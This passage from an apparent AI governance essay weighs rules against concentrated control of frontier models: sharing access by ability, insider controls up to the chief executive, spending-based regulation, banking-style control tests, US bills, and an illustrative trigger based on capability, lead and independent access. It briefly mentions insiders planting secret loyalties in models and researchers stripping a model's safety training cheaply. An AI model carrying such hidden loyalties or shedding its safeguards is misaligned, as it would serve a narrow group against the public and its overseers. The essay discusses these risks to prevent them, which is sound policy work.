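Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to either sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone in April, despite the model's hacking ability, or stop its own researchers from using it. Lawmakers could let the public version refuse dangerous requests if the staff version refused them too. But the people who build and test safeguards often need a version that doesn't refuse. An exception for them would bring back exclusive access, though for fewer people and a narrower set of abilities.

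Companies could also technically comply while still shutting outsiders out, for instance by charging them $10,000 for an hour of work that costs $10 to run. Lawmakers could cap the markup, but defining "use" would be harder, since a developer has to run a model to test it and could call months of productive work an experiment. The rule also wouldn't give customers the computing power to run as many copies as the company can.

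### Sharing different abilities with different people

Davidson and colleagues would decide how widely to share each AI ability based on how dangerous it would be if other people had it. They want the rules in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, so the deadline still depends on capability.

| Ability | Who should have it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The public, where possible | Independent bodies monitor any use that stays private |
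| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, then others | Several parties monitor the defenders |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and evaluators | Projects that use more compute need more approvals |
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies | No single person can command enough weapons for a coup |

If a developer can't safely release a strategic ability to the public, Davidson and colleagues would give access to board members, many employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, foreign officials and journalists, among others. These people should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. Equal access matters because a legislator who can ask ten questions a day could not compete with an executive who can run a million copies of the AI.

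Defenders who receive hacking abilities first also pose a risk, since they could exploit the flaws they find instead of fixing them. To reduce that risk, several people could work on each important flaw, or an AI could monitor the defenders until the fix was verified. Inside an AI company, the defenders shouldn't include executives or staff who work on the later stages of training, because those people are well placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

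For AI research, no team or small group of executives should have much more powerful tools than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute. Legitimate experiments can be hard to tell apart from preparations for a plot. For example, evaluators may have to train a model without guardrails to find out how dangerous it could be. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing such work by default, logging it, and later checking it against the researcher's official duties.

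In the military case, oversight would depend on what a factory could produce, not on its stated purpose. A plant that makes delivery drones would need supervision if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch to making armed ones. Officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or a large group could act only after several people approved the order. Davidson and colleagues also suggest hard-coded off-switches and, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

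Independent auditors with deep access would verify the sharing. They could compare digital fingerprints (short codes computed from the model weights) to check that legislators and executives were using the same model.

This scheme is hard to apply to a general model because the model's abilities come together. A developer that shares the model for legal strategy also shares its hacking ability, unless a filter blocks it. Someone must also choose the trusted recipients, and a president with that power might choose three agencies run by loyal allies. Access would then seem more widely shared than it was.

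### Controls on insiders, up to the chief executive

Sharing access with outsiders does little to stop an executive from secretly changing a model. Anthropic's recommendation on insiders addresses this. A developer that reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research would need an internal usage policy, along with compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that make the policy hard to circumvent, even for people "up to and including the company's CEO". The developer should also argue that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into its models. That argument would cover at least some secret loyalties.

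The recommendation is much stricter than Anthropic's own plan:

| | Recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep insiders with the fullest access from getting significant help toward a catastrophe | Detect concerning behavior by insiders |
| Method | Restrict or monitor what insiders can do | Log critical development work and have AI search the logs |
| Chief executive | Named explicitly | Not named |
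| Who judges the result | Ideally, third parties that oversee all leading developers | The chief executive and one other officer, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendation on its own because of a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to add safeguards and the others don't, the least careful companies will determine how fast AI develops. This is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to leave the chief executive without internal controls. Such controls would slow some research, but a company could adopt many of them without stopping development. They would also protect the public from that company's leaders, whatever its rivals did.

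The plan depends on what happens after the AI finds something suspicious in the logs. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer responsible for the policy, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also demand an external review of a risk report. These checks are meaningful, but none of them physically prevents an executive from misusing a model.

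Davidson and colleagues describe controls that would come closer to preventing a coup. One team could write the rules for a model's behavior, another could turn them into training data, and a third could run the training, so a plotter would need help from all three. Developers could also configure AI to alert independent parties if anyone asked it to help with a coup. An executive might disable the alert, but would first have to get past whoever maintained it.

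Cotra would make some of this compulsory. Alongside the sale rule, she suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. A legal duty on every developer would remove Anthropic's reason for not acting alone, but it would do less to constrain a head of government who can change the law.

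### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could also apply rules to a developer as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. The rules in their sample text cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

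Supporters of entity-based rules argue that a company's spending is a more stable basis for regulation than the properties of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. Automated research would create harder cases. If a model covered by the rules discovers a better design, and the company uses that design to train a much smaller model, lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules also cover the second model. An entity-based rule would cover both because the same company made them.

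This approach is well suited to addressing internal misuse. Regulators could ask how a company monitors insiders or uses AI in its own research, even if the company never released the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the exact duties open but mention disclosure of insider threats and high-stakes internal uses as a minimum. Regulators could verify a company's spending from its accounts and contracts.

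Companies might try to stay under the limit by splitting their spending. A developer with a $2.4 billion budget could give $800 million to each of three subsidiaries, none of which would reach the limit. But courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion in other areas by looking at who controls the subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be especially obvious in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

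The larger problem for power concentration is that spending doesn't show whether one company has capabilities the others lack. If five companies each spend $5 billion, the rule covers all of them, whether their models are equally capable or one is years ahead. A company with an unusually efficient method might also gain a lead while spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the rule could similarly miss dangerous models built behind the frontier, and argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules.

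Banking offers a precedent for rules that depend more directly on control. Under the US Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank must notify its regulator, normally 60 days in advance. Control means the power to direct the bank's management or policies, or to vote at least 25% of any class of its voting shares. In some cases regulators presume that a buyer with at least 10% has control, unless the buyer shows otherwise. They can block an acquisition if, for example, it would create a monopoly or the buyer lacks the necessary competence, experience or integrity.

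These rules apply even when the bank is financially sound, and the regulator acts before control passes to the new owner. A similar rule for AI could require notice before a merger, a government takeover or an internal decision that would let one executive bypass the usual reviewers.

The banking rule applies when somebody acquires control, but the most worrying holder of an AI system may have had control all along. A founder who already runs a company acquires nothing when its model pulls far ahead of its competitors. An AI rule would therefore have to treat a sudden lead, or a sharp fall in the number of other people with access, as an acquisition. It would also need a regulator that could resist the government, because otherwise a president who took over an AI company would only have to notify his own officials.

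### What the bills in Congress depend on

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the main duties the bills would impose, none of which depends on how exclusively someone holds a model.

| Bill | What the government could do | Where control comes in |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put evaluators inside companies, test models before internal or external use, and block dangerous releases | Could require "meaningful human oversight" |
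| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Only indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Set up independent evaluations and block dangerous models | Only indirectly |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a control-based trigger. Its evaluators would see internal models, and its oversight clause could in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would preserve some of the staff's power to refuse. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Its emergency power would begin sooner, but Sara Jacobs's office describes this power in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A slow, lawful accumulation of power probably wouldn't qualify.

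The July version of the FRONTIER Act already used characteristics of the developer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and a requirement that a company's framework cover decisions about internal use. But the bill text her office released that month, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk much as California does, so it would also miss a chief executive's exclusive use of AI for lobbying.

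Requiring approval before release could even make access more exclusive. If a review takes two months and the company uses the model in the meantime, the public falls two months further behind. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If officials can use a blocked model, the developer and the executive branch may be its only users. A bill could reduce this risk by giving Congress's own experts access whenever the executive branch gets it.

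### A combined trigger

The following rule is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It combines a capability threshold with two tests of exclusivity:

**the trigger fires if *C* ≥ 75 and (*L* > 3 or *N* < 3)**

*C* is the score of the holder's best internal model on a test of abilities that help someone gain power. *L* is the holder's lead, in months, over the best system that others can run without the holder's permission. *N* is the number of organizations with equivalent access that are independent of the holder and of one another. Organizations count as one if the same person can direct them or dismiss their heads, a rule that follows the logic of common control in banking.

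The choice of three outside organizations is a judgment. If each has an independent 30% chance of being too negligent or frightened to object, the chance that all of them fail to object is 30% with one, 9% with two and 2.7% with three. A fourth would reduce it to 0.8%, but the model could also leak from there.

When the trigger fires, the holder has a week to inform outside auditors and a legislative committee with members from several parties. If *N* is too low, the holder has 30 days to give enough independent organizations equivalent access, with the extra precautions that Davidson and colleagues suggest for hacking and weapons. If only *L* is too high, the holder can keep its lead but needs an outside body's approval to cut off any organization that already has access. In both cases, controls on insiders become mandatory.

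| Case | *C* | *L* | *N* | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company far ahead, with no outside access | 80 | 9 | 0 | **Yes**, on both tests |
| Five similar companies | 80 | 1 | 4 | No |
| A government takes sole use of all five companies' models | 80 | 8 | 0 | **Yes**, on both tests |
| One company far ahead that shares its model with four outsiders | 80 | 9 | 4 | **Yes**, on the lead |
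| Two equal companies with nobody else close | 80 | 0 | 1 | **Yes**, on the count |
| One company far ahead, but with a weaker model | 70 | 9 | 0 | No |

When only one company holds such a model, the rule works as intended. The company must give others access to meet its duties, because tighter security would leave *N* at zero. If there are five similar companies, the same capability score triggers no duties under this rule, although they would still need their usual safeguards against weapons and cybercrime.

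In the government case, the government orders all five companies to serve only the executive branch, and the best system left to everyone else is an open-weight model eight months behind. No model improves, so a capability threshold would register no change, but *L* rises from 1 to 8 and *N* falls from 4 to 0.

This result depends on the test of independence. An auditor who still treated the five companies as separate would put *N* at 4 and see nothing wrong. Sharing the models with the defense department, an intelligence agency and the commerce department wouldn't raise *N* if the president can dismiss all three heads. Giving access to a congressional support agency, the courts and a university that doesn't depend on the president for money could raise *N* to 3.

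Detecting the government's takeover is easier than reversing it. A regulator can fine a company but has little power to punish the president it works for. The legislature could withhold money and the courts could order the government to share access, if officials still obeyed them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. These might help early on, but the government can also pressure a company outside any contract, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. The rule is therefore weakest against heads of government, who account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimates.

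The last row shows the usual weakness of a fixed capability threshold, which misses a large lead if the leader's model scores below the threshold. The three-month limit also becomes too lenient when progress speeds up. If lawmakers defined the limit as three months of progress at the normal pace, it would shrink to about ten days at the ninefold pace, which is probably too short for auditors to measure reliably.

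### Objections and replies

Sharing powerful AI systems could spread dangerous skills. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from the principle that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable. It cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

This is a strong argument against publishing the most capable models, but the combined trigger doesn't require that. A developer can give outsiders access through its own servers, keep logs and block some requests. MAIAM would give vetted organizations such access to the most capable models. The two approaches are compatible if some of those organizations can check the developer. They differ over the developer's ability to revoke access, which MAIAM counts as a safety benefit. A developer that can cut off its critics at will has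 power over them, so somebody else should have to approve the decision, except perhaps for a short emergency suspension. Some additional risk of leaks would remain, and it may be better that nobody has access to the worst weapons-related abilities.

Companies also don't know what their rivals have. Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promise applies. It therefore usually has no duty to delay when it is uncertain.

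A rule about power could presume that the holder has exclusive access until it shows otherwise, as bank regulators do when they presume control. Auditors working inside several companies could run the same tests and report only whether the gap exceeded the limit, without revealing one company's results to another. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so some of the auditors needed may soon be in place. They also wouldn't need to know about rivals' secret projects to determine *N*. A hidden foreign model doesn't help a domestic court resist a coup, so auditors can leave it out of both *L* and *N*.

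Skeptics can also point out that anyone powerful enough to need restraining may be able to remove the restraint. Company policies are especially easy to change. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but think they would still help. A leader would struggle to remove some of them alone, because other powerful people benefit from them and would resist. Efficient safeguards are also harder to abolish on the pretext of productivity. And many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy, so a rule that prevents easy opportunities could stop many attempts without being unbreakable. Lawmakers could also require that any attempt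 to weaken the controls be reported immediately to the legislature, so that legislators would at least be warned.

Cotra's worry that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work is harder to answer. Her own sale rule could tighten the race, because rivals could buy the leader's best model and use it to speed up their research. A three-month limit might also discourage a careful company from building a lead that it could later use for safety work.

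The combined trigger avoids some of this because it doesn't require developers to be equal. A leader can satisfy *N* by sharing with auditors, legislators and courts, which are not racing to build the next model. It can also keep a long lead if it accepts the extra duties, and could use the time for safety work, as in Anthropic's delay promise. But a leader that wants to escape those duties still has a reason to help its rivals catch up. If the greatest danger is misaligned AI, lawmakers might reasonably drop the limit on the lead and keep only the requirement for independent access.
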